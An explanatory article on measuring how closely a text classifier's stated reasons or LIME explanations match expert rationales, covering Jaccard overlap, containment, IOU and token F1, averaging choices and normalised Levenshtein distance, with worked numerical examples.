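# Scoring a text classifier's explanations against expert rationales with word overlap and edit distance

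## Black-box text classifiers, their stated reasons and expert rationales

A text classifier is a program that reads text and assigns it one or more labels from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Some classifiers also give a reason for each label, and separate software can extract reasons from many of those that don't. If a human expert has recorded a reason for the correct label, an evaluator can measure how similar the classifier's reason is to the expert's.

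One website's privacy policy states, "We retain indefinitely all the information we gather about you". In *Entailment-Driven Privacy Policy Classification with LLMs*, Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2024) ran a language model over the paragraph containing this sentence. The model labelled the paragraph "data retention" and gave as its reason three words copied from the text, "We retain indefinitely". Suppose, as an invented comparison, that a lawyer justifying the same label marked the whole ten-word sentence. The model's reason would contain three of the lawyer's words and miss the other seven.

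An evaluator who compares the two passages usually hopes to learn whether the model chose the label because of those words, and whether a competent person would accept the reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to define and measure these two properties, faithfulness and plausibility, separately. Plausibility is how far an explanation agrees with what people regard as a good reason for the label. If lawyers would accept "We retain indefinitely" as grounds for "data retention", the reason is plausible, even if the model's decision depended on something else. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model's decision depended on. A faithful reason cites the words that moved the model towards the label, even if a lawyer would not have cited them.

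The comparison is most attractive where nobody can inspect the decision directly. A black-box classifier assigns labels to texts through inner workings that the evaluator cannot see or cannot read. A company may offer its model only through an interface that takes in text and returns a label. An evaluator who has a complete copy of a model may still be unable to read it. BERT, a 2018 language model on which many classifiers are built, has roughly 340 million numerical parameters. Classifiers of this type convert a text into a list of numbers and the list into a probability for each label. They produce no words, so any explanation has to come from somewhere else. A short decision tree, by contrast, can be inspected because a person can follow each of its steps.

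A stated reason is the text a model gives as its justification for a label. An expert rationale is the passage a domain expert marked, or the explanation the expert wrote, to justify a label. Much of the literature calls both of these "rationales". Jacovi and Goldberg have elsewhere opposed this usage, arguing that the word suggests human-like intent in a machine.

Either text can take one of two forms. An extractive explanation is copied from the input and may be a few single words, a phrase, a sentence or a whole paragraph. A free-text explanation is in the explainer's own words and can include knowledge that isn't in the input. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) give the example of two sentences labelled "contradiction", one about a white race dog running on the track and the other about it running around its owner's yard. An annotator can highlight words in both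 sentences, but the free-text explanation adds the fact that connects them: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Some labels leave nothing to highlight. For example, a comment is labelled "no personal attack" because it doesn't contain one.

### Three ways to get an explanation

The simplest way to get a classifier's reasons is to ask for them. A generative language model can give a label and then, when asked, the words that support it. Brandl and Eberle (2024) did this with four openly available models in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. In their sentiment task, they requested the supporting words only after a correct label. Researchers can also instruct the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers.

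Explanations written before the answer help much more in predicting a model's other answers than those written after it, at least in question answering. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a fourth predicted how each would answer a different question on the same passage, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Reasons written after the answer raised the rate of exactly correct predictions by about 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. The reasoning of one model, Llama, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18, so most of the useful information in that reasoning was about the passage rather than about Llama.

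A classifier that outputs only probabilities cannot give reasons for its decisions, but an evaluator can probe it by changing the input and observing the output. The result is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision. (Some authors also use "post-hoc" for reasons the model itself writes after answering.) Other post-hoc methods trace the decision back through the network's internal values, which the evaluator of a closed model cannot access.

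The remaining option is to have a second model write the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a "generator" that learns from explanations written by people and produces similar ones for the classifier's decisions. Such training favours text that people find convincing, but does not guarantee any connection with the classifier's own processing. Hong and Roth constrained their second model more tightly, giving it the parts of the input that probing had identified as influential and using it only to turn them into a fluent sentence. These rewritten explanations improved prediction by only about 2 points, whereas a fixed template that named the most influential sentence improved it by 10 to 17.

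A second model can also select a passage from the text and pass only that passage to the classifier. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *From outputs to insights*, trace this design to work by Lei and colleagues in 2016. It shows which words the classifier received but not how it used them, and the system has to be built this way from the start. For a finished black box, the practical options are to ask the classifier for its reasons, test how it responds to different inputs, or use another model to explain its outputs.

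### How LIME finds the important words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known probing method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME treats the classifier purely as something that takes in text and returns a probability. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes exactly what the standard software does with a document.

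LIME first makes altered copies of the text, 5,000 by default. For each copy, it draws a random number between one and the number of distinct words in the document, picks that many distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. It then runs the copies through the classifier and records the probability each copy receives for the label being explained, such as "data retention".

Copies that have lost only a few words tell more about the original text than copies that have lost nearly all of them, so LIME gives each copy a weight. If *t* is the share of distinct words deleted, the weight is

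exp( −(1 − √(1 − *t*))² / 2*ν*² )

where *ν*, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls off. At the default of 0.25, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98. The weight drops to 0.50 for a copy that has lost half and to 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths.

Next comes a simple stand-in for the classifier. LIME describes each copy by a row of ones and zeros, one for each word that is present and zero for each that is gone, and looks for the weighted sum of these entries that best reproduces the recorded probabilities. In symbols, it chooses the coefficients *β* that minimise

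Σ *π*ᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *β* · *z*ᵢ)² + *λ*‖*β*‖²

where *y*ᵢ is the probability for copy *i*, *z*ᵢ its row of ones and zeros (with a constant entry added), and *π*ᵢ its weight. The last term keeps the coefficients from growing needlessly large, and with 5,000 copies of a short text it has almost no effect. Take an imaginary classifier that gives "data retention" a probability of 0.9 whenever the word "retain" is present and 0.3 whenever it is absent, whatever else the text contains. The fit then gives "retain" a coefficient of very nearly 0.6 and every other word one close to zero.

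Finally, LIME reports the words with the largest coefficients, which are positive for words that pushed towards the label and negative for words that pushed against it. The user sets how many words appear.

This procedure produces a scattered list because it fits a separate coefficient for each word and does not favor adjacent words. The top five words may therefore come from five different sentences. The list also doesn't show which occurrence of a word mattered, since LIME deletes them all together. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where that would matter: "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie". A person marking the reason for a negative label would treat the two uses of "great" differently, which standard LIME cannot do. A LIME list also lacks the word order and connecting words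 of an expert's passage, which limits how an evaluator can compare the two.

LIME's list of words also depends on its settings. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document against the bandwidth and found it negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. But they proved that for simple decision trees and linear models, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the outcome.

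LIME can reveal when a classifier makes correct predictions from irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. No expert would have marked these words, so the explanation would have matched an expert rationale badly even though it correctly revealed a problem with the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, make the general point that a mismatch with human experts may come from the model rather than the explanation method.

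### How experts produce rationales

Human rationales were first used in this field as training data. A label gives a learning program the right answer but doesn't show which words in the text were responsible for it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed that annotators also highlight the evidence, as a hint to the program. They used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers read 1,800 of them, knowing the correct labels, and marked the phrases that would give someone a reason to see or avoid the film, on average between eight and nine per review.

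For each marked phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it. They then trained a classifier to favour the correct label more strongly on the original than on the copy. Accuracy on the 200 remaining reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. An ordinary classifier did clearly worse when trained on reviews without the marked phrases than on full reviews, and worse still when trained on the phrases alone. This suggests that the marked phrases held much of the evidence for the label, but that the unmarked text also held patterns a classifier could use. A year later, in *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) built a statistical model of how an annotator chooses which phrases to highlight.

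Annotators can mark their reasons for a label they are given, or they can choose the label themselves and mark their reasons as well. Zaidan and colleagues tried both, and found that labelling and marking together took three of their four annotators roughly twice as long as labelling alone, and the fourth more than four times as long. Both procedures remain in use. Brandl and Eberle used a set of 263 film-review sentences for which about eight annotators per sentence first picked a label and then marked the words that supported it. They also used a set of 250 sentences for which two native speakers with linguistic training started with the correct label.

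Annotators who explain a label someone else chose may not agree with it. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that their explanations may then be no better than guesses. They recommend having the same person supply both the label and the explanation, or at least asking annotators whether they agree with the label.

The wording of the instructions matters as much. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Herrewijnen and colleagues found a few studies whose instructions required every relevant word, and many more that required only enough to support the label. A lawyer annotating the privacy policy might mark only "retain indefinitely" under the lenient instruction but the whole sentence under the strict one. The model's "We retain indefinitely" would look close to the short passage and far from the full sentence, even though the model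 and the lawyer's opinion were the same in both cases.

Annotators who write prose often start from highlights as well. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that crowd workers for two large collections of free-text explanations, CoS-E and e-SNLI, first highlighted the important words and then wrote an explanation from them. These explanations therefore tend to share vocabulary with the input even though nobody copied it out.

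Over the following decade researchers began to evaluate machine explanations against the same material. *ERASER* (2019) put several collections with human-marked rationales into a common format and provided separate measures for agreement with people and for faithfulness. In 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović listed 65 datasets with human explanations. Most came from crowd workers, and experts helped produce only six of the 24 collections of highlights. Specialist fields such as law and medicine depend more on experts. The privacy-policy paragraph with "We retain indefinitely" comes from one such collection, in which legal experts marked the passages supporting each label.

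## Jaccard word overlap

The simplest way to compare a stated reason with an expert rationale is to count the words they have in common. A raw count favours long texts, because a model that copied out the entire privacy policy would share every word with the lawyer. Jaccard overlap corrects for this by dividing the number of shared words by the number of words that occur in at least one of the two texts. If *A* is the set of distinct words in the model's reason and *B* the set of distinct words in the expert's passage, the formula is

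J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

where |*A* ∩ *B*| is the number of words in both sets and |*A* ∪ *B*| the number in either. The score is 0 if the texts have no word in common and 1 if they use exactly the same words. It bears the name of Paul Jaccard, a botanist who compared the plant species of different Alpine districts in this way.

In this example, the model's reason is "We retain indefinitely" and the lawyer again marked "We retain indefinitely all the information we gather about you". The lawyer's passage has ten words but only nine distinct ones, since "we" occurs twice. All three of the model's words are among the nine, so the Jaccard overlap is 3/9, or 0.33.

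Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* uses the same formula, under the name "resemblance", to find near-duplicates among 30 million web pages. Broder points out that 1 − J behaves like a distance, so the distance between two texts is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. If a model's reason has an overlap of 0.8 with one lawyer's passage, and that passage has an overlap of 0.8 with a second lawyer's, the model's overlap with the second lawyer is at least 0.6. If both overlaps are 0.5, the model's reason may share no words with the second lawyer's passage.

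### What counts as a word

Silva and colleagues define their "overlap percentage" as the intersection over the union of the words in the two texts. They don't specify how they treat capital letters, word endings or very common words, and these choices can change the score considerably. The table applies five counting rules to the same two passages.

| Counting rule | Shared | In either text | Score |
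|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words, ignoring capitals | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Distinct words, with "We" and "we" as different words | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Every occurrence of a word counts separately | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Distinct words without function words | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Pairs of neighbouring words | 2 | 9 | 0.22 |

Function words are grammatical words such as "we", "the" and "about". Leaving them out raises the score here because the lawyer's longer passage contains more of them. It lowers the score of unrelated passages that share only function words. "We sell the data to advertisers" and "We delete the account on request" share two of ten distinct words, "we" and "the", so they score 0.20, or 0 without function words.

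Stemming reduces words to a common stem, so that "retain" and "retained" count as the same word. "We retain your records" and "Your records are retained" share two of six distinct words before stemming and three of five after it, so the score rises from 0.33 to 0.60. Stemming helps most when the expert or the model writes freely, because the word endings already match if both copy from the same sentence.

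Contract review has a fully specified version of the measure. In the contracts collected in *CUAD* (2021), legal experts marked the clauses that matter to a reviewer, and models try to highlight the same text. The official scoring program, Hugging Face's *compute score*, deletes full stops, commas, semicolons and colons, lowercases the text, turns slashes into spaces and splits the text at each space. It leaves quotation marks and brackets in place, so it treats "Company" with and without quotation marks as different words. It also keeps "a", "an" and "the" when measuring overlap, but drops them when testing whether two answers match exactly.

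Some of these details have little effect in practice. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) corrected its matching program to follow the official one and then reselected the confidence cut-off for each type of clause. Only one of the 40 cut-offs changed. But contract clauses are often long, so a stray quotation mark changes the score very little, whereas one mismatched word in a three-word reason can halve it.

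### Short reasons and long passages

"We retain indefinitely" scored only 0.33, even though every word is in the lawyer's passage. A reason with three correct words and six irrelevant ones would also score 0.33 if the lawyer had marked only those three. Jaccard overlap treats words the model left out the same as words it wrongly added, so the score alone doesn't show whether a reason is too short or mostly wrong.

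Broder's second measure, containment, does separate the two cases. The containment of *A* in *B* is

C(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

which is the share of the model's words that also occur in the expert's passage. For "We retain indefinitely" it is 3/3, or 1. For the reason with six irrelevant words it is 3/9. Containment depends on the direction of the comparison: the lawyer's passage is contained in the model's reason only to the extent of 3/9. A related measure, the overlap coefficient, always divides by the size of the smaller set. Despite the similar name, it is not the "overlap percentage" of Silva and colleagues, which is Jaccard overlap.

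A model can get a perfect containment score by giving only the word "we". The CUAD program has the opposite problem. When the task is to find the parties to a contract, it accepts any highlighted text that contains the expert's full answer, however much else the model highlighted. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* keeps this exception for compatibility but warns that such a match is not a judgement of legal validity. An evaluator who reports containment in both directions can tell whether a reason is too short, too long or about something else.

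The effect of length on Jaccard overlap has an exact limit. Two texts cannot share more words than the shorter one contains, and together they have at least as many words as the longer one. Therefore

J(*A*, *B*) ≤ min(|*A*|, |*B*|) / max(|*A*|, |*B*|)

If LIME returns ten distinct words and the expert's passage has thirty, the overlap cannot exceed 10/30, or 0.33, even if all ten words appear in the passage. To reach 0.5, the shorter text must have at least half as many distinct words as the longer. The user of LIME sets how many words it returns, so that setting can make a high score impossible regardless of the classifier.

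*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) removed the limit by matching the lengths. Each explanation method scores every token in a text for importance. (A token is a unit of text as the model processes it, usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.) If the human annotator marked 30 tokens, the evaluator selects the 30 highest-scoring ones, so every method could in principle reach a perfect score. On a set of film reviews, LIME's selection contained on average 37% of the tokens that the annotators had marked. Brinner and Zarrieß's own classifier, which learned to score tokens while it learned to classify, reached 54%, and a model trained on human rationales reached 63%. These differences reflect which tokens each method chose, because all of them chose the same number.

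Matching an explanation's length to the expert's works only for methods that rank tokens. A language model that answers "We retain indefinitely" has already set the length, and it gives no ranking from which to add a fourth word. Matching also requires the length of the expert's rationale, which isn't available when explaining a new text. It is useful for comparing ranking methods with each other, but it doesn't show whether a method would have chosen the right number of words by itself.

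### Negation, word order and paraphrase

Jaccard overlap gives every word the same weight, even a word like "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. Deleting "not" from "We do not share your data with third parties" reverses its meaning, but the two versions still share eight of nine distinct words and score 8/9, or 0.89. Removing function words before scoring can raise the score to 1, because many standard lists of function words include "not".

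A model can make this mistake even when it copies the text accurately. From the sentence with "not", it might extract "share your data with third parties" as its reason. The overlap with the full sentence is 6/9, or 0.67, and containment is 1. A reader can't tell from either score that the missing words include the negation.

Word order has no effect on the score. "We share data with partners, not advertisers" and "We share data with advertisers, not partners" contain the same seven words and score 1. To account for word order, Broder compares runs of neighbouring words, called shingles, instead of single words. With pairs, these two sentences share three of nine and score 0.33. The sentences with and without "not" still score 6/9, or 0.67, because deleting one word from the middle changes only the pairs around it. Longer runs would lower that score further, but Broder warns that they can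 make the measure too sensitive to small changes, since one altered word affects every run that includes it.

The opposite failure occurs when two texts express the same idea in different words. "We keep your data forever" and "Information is retained indefinitely" describe nearly the same practice, but they have no word in common and score 0. Stemming doesn't help, because "keep" and "retain" have different stems. An evaluator needs a measure that compares meanings to give such pairs credit.

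Silva and colleagues chose their measures to capture "semantic alignment and overlap", but these examples show that counting shared words captures only the overlap. Paraphrase is less of a problem in their study because the model and the legal experts both selected text from the same paragraph. It can still arise if a policy makes the same point twice and the model copies one version while the expert marks the other. For free-text explanations, where each writer chooses the words, a low Jaccard overlap is very weak evidence of disagreement.

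### Comparing positions instead of words

When both texts come from the same document, an evaluator can compare their positions in it instead of their words. The *ERASER* benchmark does this with a measure called intersection over union (IOU), a term from computer vision. IOU applies the Jaccard formula to token positions, dividing the number that both passages cover by the number that at least one covers.

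For "We retain indefinitely" and the lawyer's sentence, the IOU is 3/10, because the two occurrences of "we" are at different positions. The two versions differ more when a document repeats itself. Suppose a policy says "we retain your data" in its second and last paragraphs, and the lawyer marks the first occurrence while the model copies the second. The word sets are identical, so Jaccard overlap is 1, but IOU is 0. The word version seems fairer here. But when a film review uses "great" in two senses, only positions show which use the annotator marked.

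In medical coding, an explanation's score can depend heavily on whether it is compared with the expert's evidence by position or by wording. *MDACE* (2023), a collection of hospital records in which professional coders marked the evidence for each diagnosis or procedure code, uses both methods. It counts matching words wherever they occur partly because a coder may mark one sufficient piece of evidence and ignore others that are just as good. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, applied both methods to a new set of 150 records. Passages selected by the language model Gemini 2-Flash scored 30.1 out of 100 by position and 37.3 by wording. The tokens that a specialised coding model gave most attention scored 4.3 by position and 8.8 by wording. Passages from a system that looked for named medical conditions scored slightly lower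 by wording, at 6.1 compared with 6.3 by position.

To score by position, the evaluator must also know where in the text each reason comes from. Li and colleagues found that language models sometimes altered the text they were supposed to copy, so the researchers had to write a procedure to align each passage with the original record. A free-text explanation has no position in the text. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so the word-set version is the natural choice for it.

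ERASER uses positions to calculate two scores, token F1 and IOU F1. F1 combines precision, the share of what the model selected that is correct, with recall, the share of what the expert marked that the model found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 compares individual tokens. IOU F1 compares whole passages, and counts a model's passage as correct if its IOU with any of the expert's passages is above 0.5. ERASER doesn't require an exact match because a single extra token would prevent one, usually without changing the meaning.

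Suppose an expert marks tokens 1–10 and 51–60 of a document, and a model selects tokens 1–8 and 56–65. The first pair of passages has an IOU of 8/10 and counts as a match. The second pair shares five of fifteen tokens, and its IOU of 0.33 is too low to match. Half of the model's passages and half of the expert's are therefore matched, so IOU F1 is 0.5. At the token level, 13 of the model's 18 tokens are among the expert's 20, which gives a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.65 and a token F1 of 0.68.

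Now suppose the model selects every second token in both of the expert's passages. Its token precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its token F1 is 0.67, almost the same as before. But each selected token counts as a separate passage with an IOU of 1/10, so IOU F1 falls to 0. IOU F1 depends heavily on whether a selection is continuous, which has no effect on token F1.

The two scores therefore often disagree about which method is better. ERASER tested two versions of the select-then-classify design by Lei and colleagues. On film reviews, the version trained with human rationales scored 0.124 on IOU F1 and 0.285 on token F1. The version trained only on labels scored much lower on IOU F1 (0.012) but higher on token F1 (0.322), as would happen if its selections were scattered.

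Arshad and Shahzad (2024), in *Understanding hate speech*, found a similar reversal in explanations of a classifier for Urdu social media posts. They compared Integrated Gradients, which traces a decision back through the network, with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to the prediction. Integrated Gradients had the higher IOU F1 (0.68 against 0.49), but SHAP had the higher token F1 (0.66 against 0.50). LIME had an IOU precision of 0.87 but a recall of only 0.23. They attribute the low recall to their limit on how many words LIME could select, which they set to save computing power.

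IOU F1 and token F1 can rank two methods in opposite orders even without the 0.5 cut-off. Brinner and Zarrieß calculate a version of IOU F1 that gives each passage credit for its best IOU with any passage on the other side, however small. On film reviews, a method called MaRC, which favours long unbroken passages, scored 0.181 on this version and 0.404 on token F1. A network trained to imitate MaRC's selections scored lower on IOU F1 (0.126) but higher on token F1 (0.460). The name also varies in meaning: ferret, a software library for evaluating explanations, uses "token IOU" for the plain ratio of shared positions in one text, without passages or a cut-off. A reported "IOU" score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives its formula.

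### Converting between Jaccard and F1

For a single pair of texts, Jaccard overlap and F1 contain the same information, provided that both count the same units. Let *k* be the number of shared words, *e* the number that only the model used and *m* the number that only the expert used. Precision is *k*/(*k* + *e*), which is the containment of the model's reason in the expert's passage. Recall is *k*/(*k* + *m*). Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

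F = 2*k* / (2*k* + *e* + *m*)  and  J = *k* / (*k* + *e* + *m*)

from which it follows that

J = F / (2 − F)  and  F = 2J / (1 + J)

Jaccard overlap is always lower than F1, except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. An F1 of 0.5 corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, an F1 of 0.67 to 0.5, and an F1 of 0.8 to 0.67. "We retain indefinitely" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33, which gives it an F1 of 0.5 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, so the same reason looks considerably better when scored with F1.

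The conversion also shows that a cut-off of 0.5 is demanding. Two passages of equal length must share two thirds of their words to reach it. If they share only half, their overlap is 0.33, because the union includes the unshared half of each passage.

A pair with a higher F1 always has a higher Jaccard overlap, so both measures rank individual reasons in the same order, but they can rank systems differently when scores are averaged. Suppose one system has an F1 of 0.5 on each of two texts, and another has 0.9 on one and 0 on the other. The first system has the higher mean F1, at 0.50 against 0.45. When each score is converted to Jaccard overlap, the second system has the higher mean, at 0.41 against 0.33, because the conversion lowers middling scores more than high ones. An evaluator should therefore convert each pair's score before averaging, not convert the average.

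### Averages and cut-offs

Most studies compare many pairs of texts and must summarize the scores in one or a few numbers. CUAD counts a highlighted passage as a match if its Jaccard overlap with the expert's is at least 0.5, a threshold the researchers found "qualitatively reasonable" because it requires substantial overlap. *ContractEval* (2025), which uses the same contracts, instead reports the mean Jaccard overlap for cases where the contract contains a relevant clause. It presents the mean as a measure of whether an answer is accurate without being too wordy, much as a senior lawyer might judge a junior's work.

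The two summaries can rank systems in opposite orders. Consider two invented systems and their overlaps with an expert on four texts.

| System | Overlap on each text | Mean | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.44 | 75% |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.70 | 50% |

System A has the larger share of scores above 0.5 because three of its reasons score just above that cut-off. System B has the higher mean because two of its reasons are almost identical to the expert's and the other two score just below the cut-off. The share above 0.5 ignores how far each score lies from the cut-off, and the mean can be the same for consistent scores as for a mixture of very high and very low ones.

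A cut-off also makes the size limit more severe. "We retain indefinitely" scores 0.33, so it fails, just like a reason that shares no words with the lawyer's passage. For short texts, it also matters whether a score of exactly 0.5 passes. If an expert marks six distinct words and the model gives only three of them, the pair scores 0.5, which passes under CUAD's rule of "at least 0.5" but fails under ERASER's rule of "more than 0.5".

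When texts differ in length, the overall score also depends on how it is averaged. A macro average is the mean of the per-text scores, so every text has equal weight. A micro average pools the token counts from all texts before calculating the score, so texts with long rationales have more weight. Suppose an expert marks two tokens in one text and 40 in another. A model selects exactly the same two tokens in the first text and 40 tokens in the second, 10 of which match the expert's. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.25, which gives a macro average of 0.63, while the micro average is 12/42, or 0.29. The ferret library offers both and uses the macro average by default.

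Reporting overlap in several ranges loses less information than using a single cut-off. Silva and colleagues give the share of cases with an overlap of at least 50%, between 10% and 50%, and below 10%. In one comparison, they tested the words that LIME picked for PrivBERT, a classifier adapted to privacy policies, against text drawn at random from the same paragraphs. The two reached 50% about equally often, but the random text fell below 10% more than twice as often. With only the 50% cut-off, LIME's words would have looked hardly better than random text.

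## Normalised Levenshtein distance

Jaccard overlap ignores the order of words and the characters within them. Normalised Levenshtein distance, the other common measure, compares two texts character by character, in order. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Spaces and punctuation count as characters. The normalised version divides this number by the length of the longer text. Unlike with Jaccard overlap, a lower score means that the texts are more similar. A score of 0 means that they are identical, and 1 is the worst possible score.

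The measure comes from coding theory. Levenshtein (1965), in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*, studied codes for binary messages whose digits may be lost, added or flipped in transmission. The paper appeared in Russian, and a dictionary of algorithms from NIST, the US standards institute, lists an English translation from 1966. According to the *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015), the guide to a software library for similarity search, several researchers later independently discovered the usual method of computing the distance, in fields such as speech recognition and computational biology.

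### Computing the distance

Any two texts have a vast number of possible edit sequences between them, so a program doesn't try them all. It solves the problem for the beginnings of the two texts first and extends the answer one character at a time. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the fewest edits that turn the first *i* characters of text *a* into the first *j* characters of text *b*. Turning *i* characters into nothing takes *i* deletions, and turning nothing into *j* characters takes *j* insertions:

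D(*i*, 0) = *i*  and  D(0, *j*) = *j*

For all other cells, the program compares character *i* of *a* with character *j* of *b*. If they are the same, no new edit is necessary:

D(*i*, *j*) = D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)

If they differ, the program takes the cheapest of three options and adds one edit:

D(*i*, *j*) = 1 + min( D(*i* − 1, *j*), D(*i*, *j* − 1), D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) )

The three terms correspond to deleting the character from *a*, inserting the character from *b*, and substituting one for the other. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki prove the rule by considering the last step of a best edit sequence. That step must be one of these three edits or a character left unchanged, and the steps before it must be a best edit sequence for the shorter beginnings of the two strings.

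The table shows the result for turning "keep" into "kept". Each cell gives the distance between the letters of "keep" down to that row and the letters of "kept" across to that column.

| | (nothing) | k | e | p | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| k | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| p | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the bottom right cell, "p" and "t" differ. The cell above holds 2, and the left and diagonal cells each hold 1, so the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The two edits can be deleting an "e" and adding a "t", or changing the second "e" to "p" and the "p" to "t". Both words have four letters, so the normalised distance is 2/4, or 0.5.

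Swapping two neighbouring letters takes two edits, one deletion and one insertion. Teufel (2014), in *Addendum to Lecture 3*, gives the example of "cat" and "act", which have a Levenshtein distance of 2.

The computation needed for Levenshtein distance grows with the product of the lengths of the two texts. This matters when searching millions of long documents, but hardly at all for explanations, which are usually a phrase or a few sentences.

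### The effect of length

The model's reason, "We retain indefinitely", has 22 characters, and the lawyer's passage, "We retain indefinitely all the information we gather about you", has 62. The passage begins with the reason, so 40 insertions turn one into the other. The score is 40/62, or 0.65, which looks poor even though the passage contains the reason word for word.

No 22-character reason could have done better. An insertion or deletion changes the length of a text by one character and a substitution leaves it unchanged, so two texts are always at least as many edits apart as the difference between their lengths. They are also never further apart than the length of the longer text, because one can substitute every character of the shorter text and insert the rest. Bilardi and Schimd (2022), in *Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance*, state both limits.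 Dividing by the longer length gives

1 − (shorter length / longer length) ≤ score ≤ 1

Two texts can score 0.5 or less only if the shorter is at least half as long as the longer. Jaccard overlap has a similar limit based on the number of distinct words. An evaluator should therefore consider both texts' lengths when interpreting a score. For example, 0.65 is the best possible score for texts of 22 and 62 characters, but a bad score for two texts of 62 characters.

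Even a score at the limit is weak evidence of a good reason when the lengths are so different. Suppose the model had instead answered "We deny that we gather", which also has 22 characters. All of them occur in the lawyer's sentence in the same order. The letters of "deny" are scattered through "indefinitely", and those of "that" come from "the" and "information". Deleting the other 40 characters leaves this reason, so it also scores 0.65. Jaccard overlap separates the two, at 0.33 for the original reason and 0.18 for the invented one. A long text contains so many letters that a short text can match some of them by accident. Silva and colleagues found some pairs in their results that had a low distance despite little or no word overlap.

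A model that gives no reason scores 1 against any expert passage. If both texts are empty, the formula divides zero by zero, and the *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* sets the score to 0.

### Small edits that change the meaning

The measure gives every character the same weight, so it is even less sensitive to negation than Jaccard overlap. "We do not share your data with third parties" has 44 characters. Removing "not" and one space takes four deletions, which gives a score of 4/44, or 0.09. An evaluator would normally read that as a near-perfect match, although the two sentences have opposite meanings.

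A trivial difference can raise the score as much. If the expert marked "We retain indefinitely" and the model returned "we retain indefinitely.", the lowercase "w" and the added full stop count as two edits, and the score is 2/23, also 0.09. Lowercasing both texts and removing punctuation first removes this difference. These steps don't help detect the missing "not", which an evaluator can only find by reading the texts or testing for negation separately.

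### Word order

Edit distance adds information when word order affects meaning. "Partners pay users" and "Users pay partners" contain the same three words, so their Jaccard overlap is 1, but users receive money in the first and pay it in the second. Turning one sentence into the other takes 10 edits, and each has 18 characters, so the normalised distance is 10/18, or 0.56. The shortest sequence of edits keeps "pay" and the spaces around it, changes "partners" into "users" in five edits, and changes "users" into "partners" in another five. The score isn't higher because both words end in "ers", which can stay unchanged.

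The same sensitivity penalises changes of order that don't affect meaning, because the score depends on how many characters must be edited. "We collect names and emails" and "We collect emails and names" describe the same practice, but they are 8 edits apart and score 8/27, or 0.30. That is more than three times the distance between the sentences with and without "not".

Harmless reordering is rare in extractive explanations because the model and the expert both copy from a text with a fixed order. It is common in free-text explanations, where one writer may mention the cause first and another the effect. A high edit distance between two free-text explanations is therefore weak evidence that they disagree.

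### Scattered words and separate passages

Edit distance needs two continuous strings of characters, but some explanations aren't continuous. Silva and colleagues considered the distance "not applicable" to LIME's scattered words and scored them only by word overlap.

An evaluator could join the words into one string, but the score would then depend on their order. Suppose LIME picks "retain" and "indefinitely" and an expert has marked the phrase "retain indefinitely". In document order, the joined words match the phrase exactly and score 0. If they are ordered by coefficient and "indefinitely" has the larger one, the same two words score 14/19, or 0.74. The separator also affects the score, since a comma between words adds a character that the expert's text doesn't have.

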